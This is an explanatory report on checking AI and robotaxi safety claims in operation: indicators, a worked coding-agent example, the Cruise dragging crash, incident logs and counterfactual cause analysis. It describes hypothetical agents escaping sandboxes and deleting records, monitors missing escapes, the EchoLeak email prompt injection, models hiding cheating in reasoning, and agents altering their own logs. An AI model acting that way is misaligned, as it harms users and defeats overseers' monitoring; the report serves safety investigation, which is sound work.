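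Setting the alarm at six harms reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 1.7%. But if the true rate were three times the limit, the developer would miss the problem about 45% of the time. No alarm level avoids both errors. The developer should therefore publish the alarm level with the limit before any data come in, and say how often it will check, because frequent checks make a false alarm more likely.

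UL 4600 distinguishes lagging from leading indicators. Lagging indicators count what has already gone wrong for the system as a whole, such as deaths, crashes and near hits. Leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble, such as sensor malfunctions or unexpected activations of a fail-safe. The standard does not accept a safety case that relies on lagging indicators alone. It also recommends comparing predictions from the leading indicators with later lagging results, and adjusting the leading indicators if they predicted badly.

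The standard gives many examples of indicators, but Ratiu and colleagues found that the reasons for expecting them to keep a system safe often remain implicit, so they wrote the argument out. Its top claim is that the indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. For this to be true, the indicators must cover the important parts of the safety case, the developer must collect and analyse violations in time, and its response must work. The researchers then looked for objections to their own argument. For instance, there may be no sufficient set of indicators in a changing environment, and a warning may come too late to act on.

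Ratiu and colleagues propose further measurements, called meta-SPIs, to reveal when the indicators themselves are failing. One detects losses that occur even though no lower-level indicator has been violated. Others detect new violations that arrive before staff have finished analysing the previous ones, or violations that continue after a supposed fix. They have not yet validated the meta-SPIs in practice, but the one for unexplained losses takes little extra effort because it uses only data already collected for the other indicators.

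### Updating the safety case

Indicators are of little use if the safety case describes an earlier version of the system. Wagner and Carlan propose a live safety case, which links each claim to current test results and operating data. When engineers change the system, software identifies the parts of the argument that the change affects. At release, every indicator should be within its limit, but there will be too little data to have much confidence in that. Confidence should grow as the system operates. If an indicator shows a violation, the developer should investigate, and may have to take the whole fleet out of service until it has found the cause and corrected either the system or the argument.

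UL 4600 also requires developers to record which configuration of the product each measurement came from. For an AI agent, this would mean keeping separate counts for each model version. If version 5 handles a tenth of the tasks and causes harm five times as often as version 4, the combined rate rises by only 40%, which developers could easily mistake for chance.

Research on AI safety cases has paid little attention to writing claims that operation can prove wrong. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions based on it. Many studies argued that a system was "no worse than" some alternative without establishing how safe the alternative was, or how much worse would be unacceptable. Lee and colleagues propose templates in which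 the developer must state the threshold or comparison, the quality standards for the evidence, and the events that will trigger a fresh check.

Two of the four reusable argument patterns concern claims that need checking over time. The continuous-evolution pattern supports the claim that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. It requires a controlled update process, a comparison with the previous version, indicators that stay within limits set beforehand, and a record of who approved the revised safety case. The threshold-comparator pattern applies when a system must meet several numerical limits at once. The developer must state in advance how it will combine them and explain which takes priority if they conflict.

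The comparison in the continuous-evolution pattern requires "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous version, which a developer can achieve by testing too little, since small tests rarely produce significant results. Elsewhere the framework uses a better standard, which requires confidence that any deterioration is smaller than a stated margin. Even with that standard, comparing each version only with the one before it lets small losses accumulate. Ten updates that each raised the rate of harm by 10% would together multiply it by about 2.6, so the developer should also compare each new version with the original.

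The paper's worked example is a government tender process in which GPT-4o replaces one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, the human and the AI were inconsistent with each other 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans and an accepted limit of 5%. These numbers can be checked, but they are used to support a broader claim that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. Two reviewers can agree on an unfair decision, so fairness would need its own indicator, measured on real tenders.

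### Seven harms where the limit allows two

The coding agent shows what well-chosen counts can do. Suppose that it completes 2 million tasks and causes seven severe harms, where the developer's limit allows an average of two. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of different counts of rare, independent events. At exactly the permitted rate, the probability of seven or more harms is:

1 − e^−2 × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5! + 2⁶/6!) ≈ 0.005

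That is about 0.5%, so the claim of one harm per million tasks is in serious doubt. The harms alone do not show why, because the developer should expect seven if the agent makes harmful attempts 3.5 times as often as C1 allows, the sandbox leaks 3.5 times as much as C2 allows, or the monitor misses 35% of the attempts that escape.

The developer can tell these possibilities apart by counting the events at each stage. Each stage's limit is calculated from the number of events that reached that stage, so an excess at one stage doesn't make the next one look worse than it is.

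| Stage | Limit | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts in 2 million tasks | 2,000 (1 in 1,000, from C1) | 1,900 |
| Attempts that escape the sandbox | 19 (1% of 1,900, from C2) | 18 |
| Escapes that the monitor misses | 1.8 (10% of 18, from C3 and A2) | 7 |

Only the last count is over its limit. If the monitor missed one escape in ten, the probability that it would miss seven or more out of 18 would be about 0.1%, by the binomial distribution. The problem is therefore in C3, the claim that the monitor stops at least 90% of harmful attempts, or in A2, the assumption that it works as well on escapes as on other attempts.

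The two counts within their limits support C1 more strongly than C2. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the agent would make 1,900 or fewer attempts only about 1% of the time, so C1 is well supported. The attempts also came from customers' own tasks, so this result no longer depends on A1, the assumption that test tasks resemble real use. For C2, a sandbox that leaked 1.4% of attempts would still produce 18 or fewer escapes about one time in twenty. But a somewhat leakier sandbox would not explain why the monitor missed seven of the escapes.

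All this requires a record of attempts from a source other than the monitor, because the monitor's own record would omit the attempts it missed.

To find out whether C3 or A2 failed, the developer stages 400 harmful attempts in a closed environment, half inside the sandbox and half outside. The monitor misses 16 of the 200 inside (8%) and 76 of the 200 outside (38%), a difference far too large to be due to chance. Since about 99% of real attempts stay inside, the overall miss rate is about 8.3%, which is consistent with C3. A2 is the assumption that failed. At a 38% miss rate, 18 escapes would lead to about 6.8 harms, which accounts for nearly all of the seven.

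If the developer had attached one indicator to each numbered claim, no indicator would have shown a violation. The agent's attempts, the sandbox's leaks and the monitor's overall miss rate were all within their limits, but the harms exceeded their limit. The meta-SPI for unexplained losses detects this pattern, which suggests a fault in something the developer was not measuring, in this case an assumption.

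The developer now has to withdraw A2 from every argument that uses it, including those for other products with the same sandbox and monitor. With the measured miss rate of 38%, the limits in C1 and C2 support a bound no tighter than 3.8 severe harms per million tasks. The developer could also give A2 its own indicator, for example by staging attempts inside and outside the sandbox every month and comparing the miss rates.

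### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of an empty Cruise taxi and fled. The taxi hit her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

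Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. After a collision, the taxi's software either stopped the car where it was or pulled over, depending partly on whether the impact was at the front or the side. The software worked this out from its tracking of nearby objects just before contact. The pedestrian was on the ground, and the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software wrongly located her beside the car, registered a side impact and began to pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but an error in its map led the software to reject that position.

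Neither firm reviewed Cruise's safety processes, so an outsider has to reconstruct the argument for pulling over. It probably included at least these premises:

- P1: After a side collision, pulling out of traffic is safer than staying still.
- P2: The software can tell a side collision from a frontal one.
- P3: Tracking just before the impact shows where the person is.

Exponent identified the false side-impact reading as the root cause of the second movement. On that account, P3 failed, and P2 failed with it. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who helped write UL 4600, puts more weight on the decision to let the car move. The software treated any unidentified object as a possible pedestrian, so it had already flagged a possible collision with a person. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), he argues that the car should then have waited for remote staff to approve any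 movement. The staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already dragging the pedestrian by then.

These accounts are compatible, but they lead to different corrections. Better collision detection would repair P2, but the car could still move by itself whenever it registered a side impact. Koopman's rule would also protect people when detection is wrong for a reason nobody has thought of, so it is the safer lesson. On both accounts, the failed assumption was that the software had the right information about where the person was before the car moved. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise may have favoured pulling over because the public and city officials had criticised its taxis for blocking traffic, although the investigation does not confirm this.

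No public evidence shows that Cruise had an indicator for this assumption. The redacted text could describe one, but Cruise made its own risk estimate after the crash, which suggests it had no indicator. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company spent about three weeks after the crash reviewing past driving data and running simulations. It concluded that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise could have begun such a study before the crash, though it would have been harder without knowing what to look for. Staff described the scenario as an "insane hypothetical" even after it had happened.

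Counting injuries would not have given a warning. Cruise said this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At the rate it later estimated, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles was between 5% and 39%, so a clean record was likely whether or not the flaw existed. The chief executive still cited the overall safety record when the company decided to keep its taxis running after the crash. Counting malfunctions would not have helped either, because Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

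A better indicator would have been the share of contacts, including harmless ones, in which the software misidentified which side of the car was hit. Staff could have checked each reading against the video. Another useful indicator would have been how often the software lost track of a pedestrian within a few metres of the car. Koopman notes that the software lost track of this pedestrian when the other car hit her, and that it never regained a stable track.

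Any indicator also depends on what people report. Cruise's staff initially classified the collision as minor, and the company's first two written reports to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), left out the dragging. Anyone using those reports to track behaviour after collisions would have found nothing unusual.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The company then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles, saying the update would have kept the taxi still. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that when the regulator closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased business and had no automated vehicles on public roads. Operating data will therefore never show whether the corrected software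 worked as Cruise claimed.

### Harms too rare to count

Waiting for the count of severe harms to exceed its limit means accepting those harms. Showing that the rate is low can also take far too long. Supporting a limit of one harm per million tasks with 95% confidence takes about 3 million harm-free tasks, by the same calculation used to get C1's bound from 3,000 clean tests. The yearly limit of one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' sketch would take about 30 million harm-free years.

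Developers therefore have to count events that come before the harm. In the coding agent's first 2 million tasks, the monitor stopped 11 of the 18 attempts that escaped the sandbox. These near misses help measure how well the sandbox works. They are less useful for judging the monitor, because every escape it misses is a severe harm. At the observed rate of nine escapes per million tasks, the developer would have needed about 22 million tasks to collect 200 real escapes, and customers would have suffered about 76 severe harms. The staged attempts supplied the same number of trials without harming anyone, but engineers can stage only the kinds of escape they can think of.

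Near misses must also involve the mechanism the claim is about. NHTSA lists 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians but only five collisions, three of which caused injuries. (It gives no dates for the five, so they are hard to reconcile with Cruise's statement about its first pedestrian injury.) The conflicts are a good basis for judging how well the cars avoided people, but they show almost nothing about what the cars did after hitting someone, because nearly all involved no contact. To test a claim about what the cars do after a collision, the developer would have had to examine minor collisions or stage them with dummies.

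A change in the number of reported near misses can be hard to interpret. More reports may mean that the system has become more dangerous or that staff have become better at noticing problems, and fewer may mean that the monitor has got worse. One remedy is to hide staged attempts among ordinary ones and record what share the monitor or the staff notice. If that share stays constant, a rise in reports is much more likely to mean that the system has become more dangerous.

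Indicators are harder to check for catastrophes that have never happened. UL 4600's advice to check leading indicators against lagging ones works only if some losses have occurred. Where none have, a developer can test parts of the path to disaster, such as whether more escapes lead to more minor damage, but must assume the last step. Some failures may also give no warning. If a model behaved well until it had a rare opportunity to do serious damage, every indicator would stay within its limits until then. Even a long period without violations is therefore weak support for a claim about catastrophic risk.

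A violation can still be strong evidence against such a claim if the developer chooses a precursor that should practically never occur if its argument is right. For example, a single event can disprove the claim "No agent runs outside its sandbox for more than ten minutes without a member of staff knowing", long before anyone is hurt. The developer will be tempted afterwards to call the event an edge case, as Cruise's chief executive did, so it should decide before release what it will do after one violation, including whether it will suspend the system.

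## The logs and version records an investigator needs

The coding agent's developer could trace seven harms to assumption A2 because it had counted attempts, escapes and misses separately. An investigator who starts from a single harmful action needs a more detailed record, called provenance, of the model version, settings, data, tests and approvals behind it. The investigator can then work back from the action to the safety claim that should have ruled it out.

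### From the deleted records to the claim

Suppose the hospital finds its patient records gone. The database log shows that an account called "maintenance" deleted them at 2.14 a.m. Two of the hospital's scripts and several copies of the coding agent use that account, so the investigator needs an identifier for the script or copy that sent the command. That identifier leads to one copy of the agent and its transcript, the full sequence of text, commands and results from the task. A technician had asked the agent to free up disk space. The agent escaped the sandbox through a shared folder and deleted the database, and the monitor rated the command harmless.

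The configuration record shows version 4 of the agent running with version 2 of the monitor. According to the developer's test report, that monitor stopped 93% of staged attempts, but the test files show that all of them took place inside the sandbox. The safety argument cites the report for C3, the claim that the monitor stops at least 90% of harmful attempts, but offers no evidence for A2, the assumption that the monitor works as well on escapes as it does inside the sandbox. The investigator therefore has reason to examine A2, although a single miss is still compatible with both C3 and A2 being true.

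| Link | What to record | Who usually holds it | What an investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | Command, target, time and result | The customer, or whoever runs the affected system | What happened, and when |
| Agent instance and account | Identifier of the running copy, its account and permissions, who set the task | The customer and the company hosting the agent | Whether an agent did it, and which one |
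| Transcript and tool calls | Instructions, documents read, outputs, tool responses, monitor scores | The developer, or the company that built the product on its model | Whether the agent misread the request, obeyed an attacker or met a faulty tool |
| Configuration | Model version, system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), safeguard settings | The developer, and the customer for settings it controls | Which tests apply to this system |
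| Test results | Tasks, raw transcripts, grading method and scores for that version | The developer, sometimes an outside tester | Whether the evidence was accurate and relevant |
| Claim | Wording, identifier, evidence cited, approver and date | The developer | What the developer was relying on |

The configuration record is the easiest to overlook. Without it, even a company with a complete transcript and test report can't show whether the tests were run on the system that caused the harm.

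The six possible findings about a safety argument call for different records.

| Finding | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The hazard was never addressed | The list of hazards and the argument as they stood at approval, compared with the transcript |
| An assumption about use or environment broke | The customer's settings and their change history, compared with the conditions of approval |
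| The evidence was wrong | Raw test transcripts and the grading script, since a summary score would hide the error |
| The inference did not hold | The test plan and the written argument, with a sample of real tasks for comparison |
| The evidence was sound but the claim was false | The claim's exact wording, new measurements on an archived copy of the same version, and counts from operation |
| A residual risk came true | The accepted limit, with its date and approver, and the number of harms and of all tasks completed |

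To reach any of these findings, an investigator needs both the operating logs and something the developer wrote or measured before the incident. A company that logs everything its agent does, but discards its test files and never writes down its assumptions, will be able to explain what happened but not which claim was wrong.

### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) bases its choice of which records to keep on the causes an investigator might have to test. It sorts these causes into three groups, drawing on methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error. Design choices make an agent prone to some failure, circumstances set it off, and the agent then makes a mistake that leads to the harm.

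| Group | What it covers | Records specific to it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code connecting the model to users and tools) | System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs, and artifacts such as the code itself |
| Contextual factors | An unclear or conflicting task, tools that are faulty, insecure or too powerful, and information that is missing, false or malicious | User prompts, outside information such as web pages, and details of each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
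| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | None; the shared records below apply |

The model's reasoning text, its responses and actions, and log metadata such as timestamps help with all three groups. The exact settings and access to the model also help with all three, mainly for reconstructing the event.

"Cognitive" here describes visible flaws in behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. In the paper's example, an agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation), fail to realise that subscriptions need recurring bills (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making) or leave out error handling (action).

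The paper matches records to causes too narrowly when it links user prompts only to contextual factors. An investigator looking for a cognitive error needs the agent's inputs as well as its outputs, because the investigator has to read a request to show that the agent misunderstood it, or a web page to show that the agent overlooked it.

Ezell and colleagues also separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask.

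| Category | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version, or the relevant parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every model and software component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Links to public documents, the exact model and system version, and settings such as the random seed where these aren't sensitive | Training details, test methods and results, safeguards, and a change log for each version; in severe cases, access to the code and model |
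| Tools | Name, version, abilities, instructions, access requirements and what the tool collects about users | What the agent tried to do, what came back, how it got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The paper applies the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information suggests a cause in every group. The scaffolding did not filter the email or block the disclosure, the inbox was open to malicious text, and the model either failed to recognise the instructions as an attacker's or recognised them and complied anyway. An investigator would need the logs and reasoning text to tell which of these two model failures occurred, and neither record is public.

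Finding a cause of this kind does not identify the failed claim, which depends on what the developer's argument said about hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to retain test results, which give an investigator most of what is needed to identify the claim, but they do not ask developers to record which claim each result supported.

### Approvals and registers of assumptions

The missing information is in records about the organisation. Sidhu and colleagues list design changes made after release, documented safeguards, registers of risk assumptions, oversight structures, and the routes for approving decisions and escalating concerns. A register of risk assumptions would have an entry for A2, ideally with the person responsible and the date of the last check. An assumption that someone recorded but nobody checked will lead to a different recommendation from one that nobody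 noticed.

Their monitoring guidelines also call for a time-stamped history of model updates, further training, changes to safety filters and tool access, and deployment approvals. For the altitude-warning system, this history would have shown who agreed to suppress alerts around Guam and whether they had considered the effect on safety. The guidelines also recommend preserving outside evidence, such as user complaints and news coverage, because it can reveal harms that don't appear in any log.

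Of the 11 developers whose safety frameworks Sidhu and colleagues reviewed, only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly mention tracing what happens after a model leaves the developer's control. NVIDIA's method is a watermark showing that one of its models produced an output, which helps with only the first steps of tracing an incident to the failed safety claim. The review covered public documents, so internal practice may be better.

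### Identifying one agent among many copies

Two agents launched from the same release have the same version tag and weights (the numbers that training produces). *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) therefore treats both as partial identifiers, which narrow the search to a group of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends persistent identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical copies, so that an investigator can attribute an action to one of them.

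Investigators can trust an identifier only as much as they trust whoever issued it. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that nobody can enforce a unique identity for each copy without tying it to particular hardware. This is a serious obstacle for stolen or openly released models, but it matters less for an agent that runs on its developer's own servers, where the developer can number every session.

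Agents that pass work to other companies' agents are harder to trace. Suppose the hospital's agent asks a software supplier's agent to clear old files, and the supplier's agent calls a third at a storage company. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each agent log who called it, the task, the permissions used, the time and the outcome. Every entry also carries an identifier for the whole job and another for the task that requested the current one. An investigator can then follow the requests back to the technician.

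Without shared identifiers, investigators would have to match log entries by time. If the storage company handles ten requests a second and its clock may be two seconds fast or slow, about 40 requests could be the right one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the log trails coherent. That is sensible when one company coordinates everything, but a chain of independent suppliers may have no such company.

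Standards work in this area is at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). At a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, one session dealt with tracing what agents do on people's behalf (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). *AI Identity* found in April that no technical standard covered a delegation from start to finish.

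### Updated and retired models

A customer's log may contain only the product's name. If the developer has since changed the system without announcing it, an investigator may match the incident with tests of a different version.

Investigators need more than a record of the model version. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company attributed this to a modified system prompt, a change that a record of the model's weights would not have revealed.

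Developers could identify each configuration by a hash of its files, a short string that in practice changes whenever any of the files change. The files would include the weights, system prompt, scaffolding, filters, tool permissions and settings. Developers would record the hash on every transcript and test report. If the hash on the incident transcript doesn't match the one on the test report, the investigator knows that the developer tested a different configuration, and the change log should show what differed.

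Reconstructing an incident may require the same model version and surrounding software, as Ezell and colleagues note, which is a problem if the developer has retired the model. Storing the weights is fairly easy, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. Keeping the model runnable is harder, because it may depend on old software, particular chips and outside services that have since changed. A newer model is a poor substitute, because if it handles the hospital's request safely, the developer may simply have fixed the problem.

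It would be reasonable for a developer to keep a retired model runnable for as long as it cites that model's test results in a current safety argument. Once the developer can no longer run the model, nobody can repeat those tests, and an investigator has to rely on stored transcripts.

### What reasoning text can and can't show

Many models write out their reasoning before acting, which can be very informative for an investigator looking for an explanation. Ezell and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's models described plans to cheat before carrying them out. The Singapore Consensus recommends logging reasoning in some detail, including plans the agent rejected and how retrieved documents affected its decisions.

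However, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the action. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that when developers penalise a model for reasoning about cheating, it can learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it. If the hospital's agent wrote "these are duplicate files, so deleting them is safe", it may have made an honest mistake about the files. Or the sentence may have had little influence, and the agent would have deleted the files anyway.

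An investigator should treat the reasoning as a source of hypotheses and check it against the tool calls. If the agent never listed the files' contents, it had no basis for calling them duplicates, whatever it wrote. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST asked how organisations can ensure that agents log their "actions and intent" in tamper-proof ways. That question will be hard to answer, because protecting a statement of intent from later changes doesn't make it accurate.

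### Tampering

An agent with broad access to a computer, or an attacker who has taken control of the agent, may be able to alter the agent's log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite. The paper recommends letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and using storage that either accepts only additions or reveals any changes.

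Hashes can reveal changes. Each entry includes a hash computed from its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

hash 5 = H(entry 5, hash 4)

If someone edits entry 3, hash 3 no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Someone who controls the entire log could recompute all the hashes, so the operator should regularly send the latest one to an outside party. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes anchoring records this way to a public log or shared ledger. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes using a blockchain for agents that work on long tasks. A regulator or auditor could also keep the hashes, which would probably be enough for most investigations.

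A chain of hashes shows that nobody altered an entry after it was written, but the entry may have been false or incomplete from the start. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites guidance that systems should create each record when the event happens, not reconstruct it when the job is finished. A separate program should write each entry, since an agent that reports its own actions can leave some out.

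### Logging duties and standards

The main legal duty to keep logs comes from *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring after release. The article sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

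The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers, the companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

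These duties would help with the beginning of the record chain. However, they don't explicitly require the log to contain the system prompt, the safeguard settings or a link to test results, and a general coding agent may not count as high-risk. The definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes the provider planned for in its original assessment, so an investigator couldn't rely on it to capture every update.

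Two draft standards give more detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging by AI systems. prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it and is meant to help companies comply with Article 12. In June 2026, the international standard was in final draft and the European one was out for comment, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

*EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. Under that draft, systems would log routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. Much of the required content concerns errors, including error codes, severity, retries and recovery steps. Those details are useful when a system fails visibly, but the command that deleted the hospital's records probably returned a success message. The draft prescribes no fixed data format,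 so an investigator would depend heavily on which routine events the developer chose to record. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a section on continually reassessing that choice.

The Act also protects the system itself as evidence. The European Commission's *Article 73* page states that after a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The provider can make the change once it has told them, so an investigator would want it to save a copy of the original system first. The Centre for the Governance of AI has called for rules on preserving data.

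### How long to keep the records

Storage cost should be a fairly small obstacle for text logs. If each of the coding agent's 2 million tasks produced 1 megabyte of logs, the total would be 2 terabytes. If an agent that works through a web browser saved 200 screenshots of half a megabyte per task, the same number of tasks would produce 200 terabytes. A developer would find that expensive enough to be selective, but could keep the text and delete most of the images.

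Privacy is the stronger reason to delete logs. A full transcript may contain medical details, passwords or confidential business plans. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that complete logs are a valuable target for attackers, and Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes work out who the data describes even after names are removed. Flanagan asks what identifying an agent means for the person it acts for. A permanent identifier could let companies link that person's activities across many services. A new identifier for each task would reveal less, as long as the company hosting the agent keeps a protected record of which tasks belong together.

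Companies already compromise between keeping and deleting records. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no data by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest that strict conditions for these agreements could reduce misuse. But vetting customers does little to prevent an agent's own mistakes, and if an agent made one under such an agreement, the developer would have no transcript of it.

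Keeping flagged transcripts for longer than unflagged ones biases the evidence available for checking safety claims. The coding agent's developer would keep transcripts of the 11 escapes its monitor stopped but, after 30 days, delete those of the seven it missed, unless a customer complained in time. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A random sample of unflagged transcripts would help show whether customers' tasks resemble the tests, but a 1% sample would have about a 7% chance of including any of the seven missed escapes.

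Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an investigation requires it. They would also keep logs longer in riskier settings, such as when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions, even if nothing has gone wrong. The initial period should depend on how long harms take to surface. Thirty days may be enough for a deleted database, but an error an agent introduced into a payroll program could go unnoticed until the end of the tax year. Developers also sometimes learn only later what to look for. In 2026 Anthropic could search for further incidents because it still had its test transcripts.

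The privacy objection applies mainly to transcripts. Configuration records, change logs, approvals, the wording of claims and test results from artificial tasks contain little about users. Developers could keep these records for as long as any current safety argument relies on them. Complete transcripts need a shorter retention period, encryption and a record of who reads them. For agents that can do serious damage, a reasonable default would be six months, the EU's minimum for logs from high-risk systems. That period should be extended automatically as soon as anyone reports harm.

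## Testing causes by replaying an incident with one thing changed

Even complete records show only what happened. The hospital's logs, for example, can't show whether a better monitor would have saved the patient records. To find out, an investigator needs a counterfactual test, which means changing one factor, keeping the rest the same and checking whether the harm still happens. Lawyers call the simplest version the but-for test, under which a factor caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

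### Why-Because Analysis

Why-Because Analysis, which Ladkin and Loer explain in *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, applies this kind of test to whole accidents. The investigator lists the significant events and conditions, then works out which caused which, using a test based on the philosopher David Lewis's work on counterfactuals, and draws a graph that links each event to its causes. The investigator also checks that the causes listed for each event are together enough to produce it. If an aircraft stalls at 6,000 feet and hits the ground, the stall passes the but-for test, but a crew can usually recover from a stall at that height, so the graph must also include the crew's failure to recover in time.

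This second check exposed a gap in the official report on the DC-10 that crashed at Chicago in 1979. An engine tore off the left wing during take-off, and the slats on that wing, movable panels that help an aircraft fly slowly, retracted. The NTSB's statement of probable cause listed no step between the retraction and the stall. Yet simulator tests in the same report showed that the crew could still have controlled the aircraft above the left wing's new stall speed of 159 knots. The missing step was that the pilots flew too slowly. They were following the airline's procedure for an engine failure, and the warnings that would have alerted them had stopped working. Without that step, the loss of the warnings seems irrelevant, because the warnings could have prevented the stall only by prompting the pilots to fly faster. Ladkin and Loer found that the manufacturer's public account of the accident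 also omitted the step.

The hospital's investigator could make the same mistake by writing that the records disappeared because the agent escaped. An escaped agent without a suitable password could not have deleted them, so the graph must also include the maintenance account's permission to delete the database. The developer may never have made a claim about that permission. The check for missing causes is therefore at least as useful as the but-for test for tracing failed claims. However, Ladkin and Loer accept that logic alone cannot show that the list of factors is complete.

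### Two safeguards and two faults

The but-for test is less helpful when more than one failure passes it. Restoring either the sandbox or the monitor would have saved the hospital's records, so both failures pass and are rightly counted as causes. But the test provides no basis for ranking them, and each team can truthfully say that the other team's safeguard would have prevented the harm if it had worked.

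Replaying an incident with one thing changed works less well when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose a monitor missed a command that deleted records because its alert threshold was too high and a filter made it skip every command from the maintenance account. Either fault alone would have made it miss the command. If the investigator replays the event with only the threshold or only the filter corrected, the records still disappear, so they would wrongly rule out both faults.

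A physical accident can also still happen after one possible cause is removed. In 1999, fuel sprayed from a generator filter on the bulk carrier *Nanticoke* and caught fire. According to *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, the fuel probably ignited on either an uncovered exhaust manifold or a protruding indicator tap. If both were hot enough, covering just one might not have prevented the fire.

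The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause that deals with such cases. They first published it in 2001, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. The investigator starts with a model of the incident, in which each factor is a variable and equations state how the factors depend on one another. In the simplified version, X = x is an actual cause of the harm H if three conditions hold:

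1. X really had the value x, and H really happened.
2. There is another value x′, and a set W of other factors, such that H would not have happened if X had been x′ while the factors in W kept their real values w. In symbols: [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬H.
3. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

X can be one factor or several. If W is empty, the second condition is just the but-for test.

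For the two safeguards, let L = 1 mean that the sandbox leaked and M = 1 that the monitor missed the command. Once the agent has made its attempt, H = L ∧ M, where ∧ means "and". Setting either variable to 0 removes the harm, so the leak and the miss are both actual causes. For the two faults, let T = 1 mean that the threshold was too high and F = 1 that the filter skipped the command. Then M = T ∨ F, where ∨ means "or". Setting only one of them to 0 leaves the harm in place, but setting both to 0 removes it, so the actual cause is the pair {T, F}, and each fault is part of it. Under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version, each fault is a cause in its own right.

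Holding some factors at their real values helps when one cause acts before another can. Suppose a second copy of the agent was due to delete the same database at 2.20 a.m., six minutes after the first copy deleted it. The first copy's command fails the but-for test, because the records would have been lost without it. But the second copy never deleted anything. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the first command, the records survive, so the first command was the cause.

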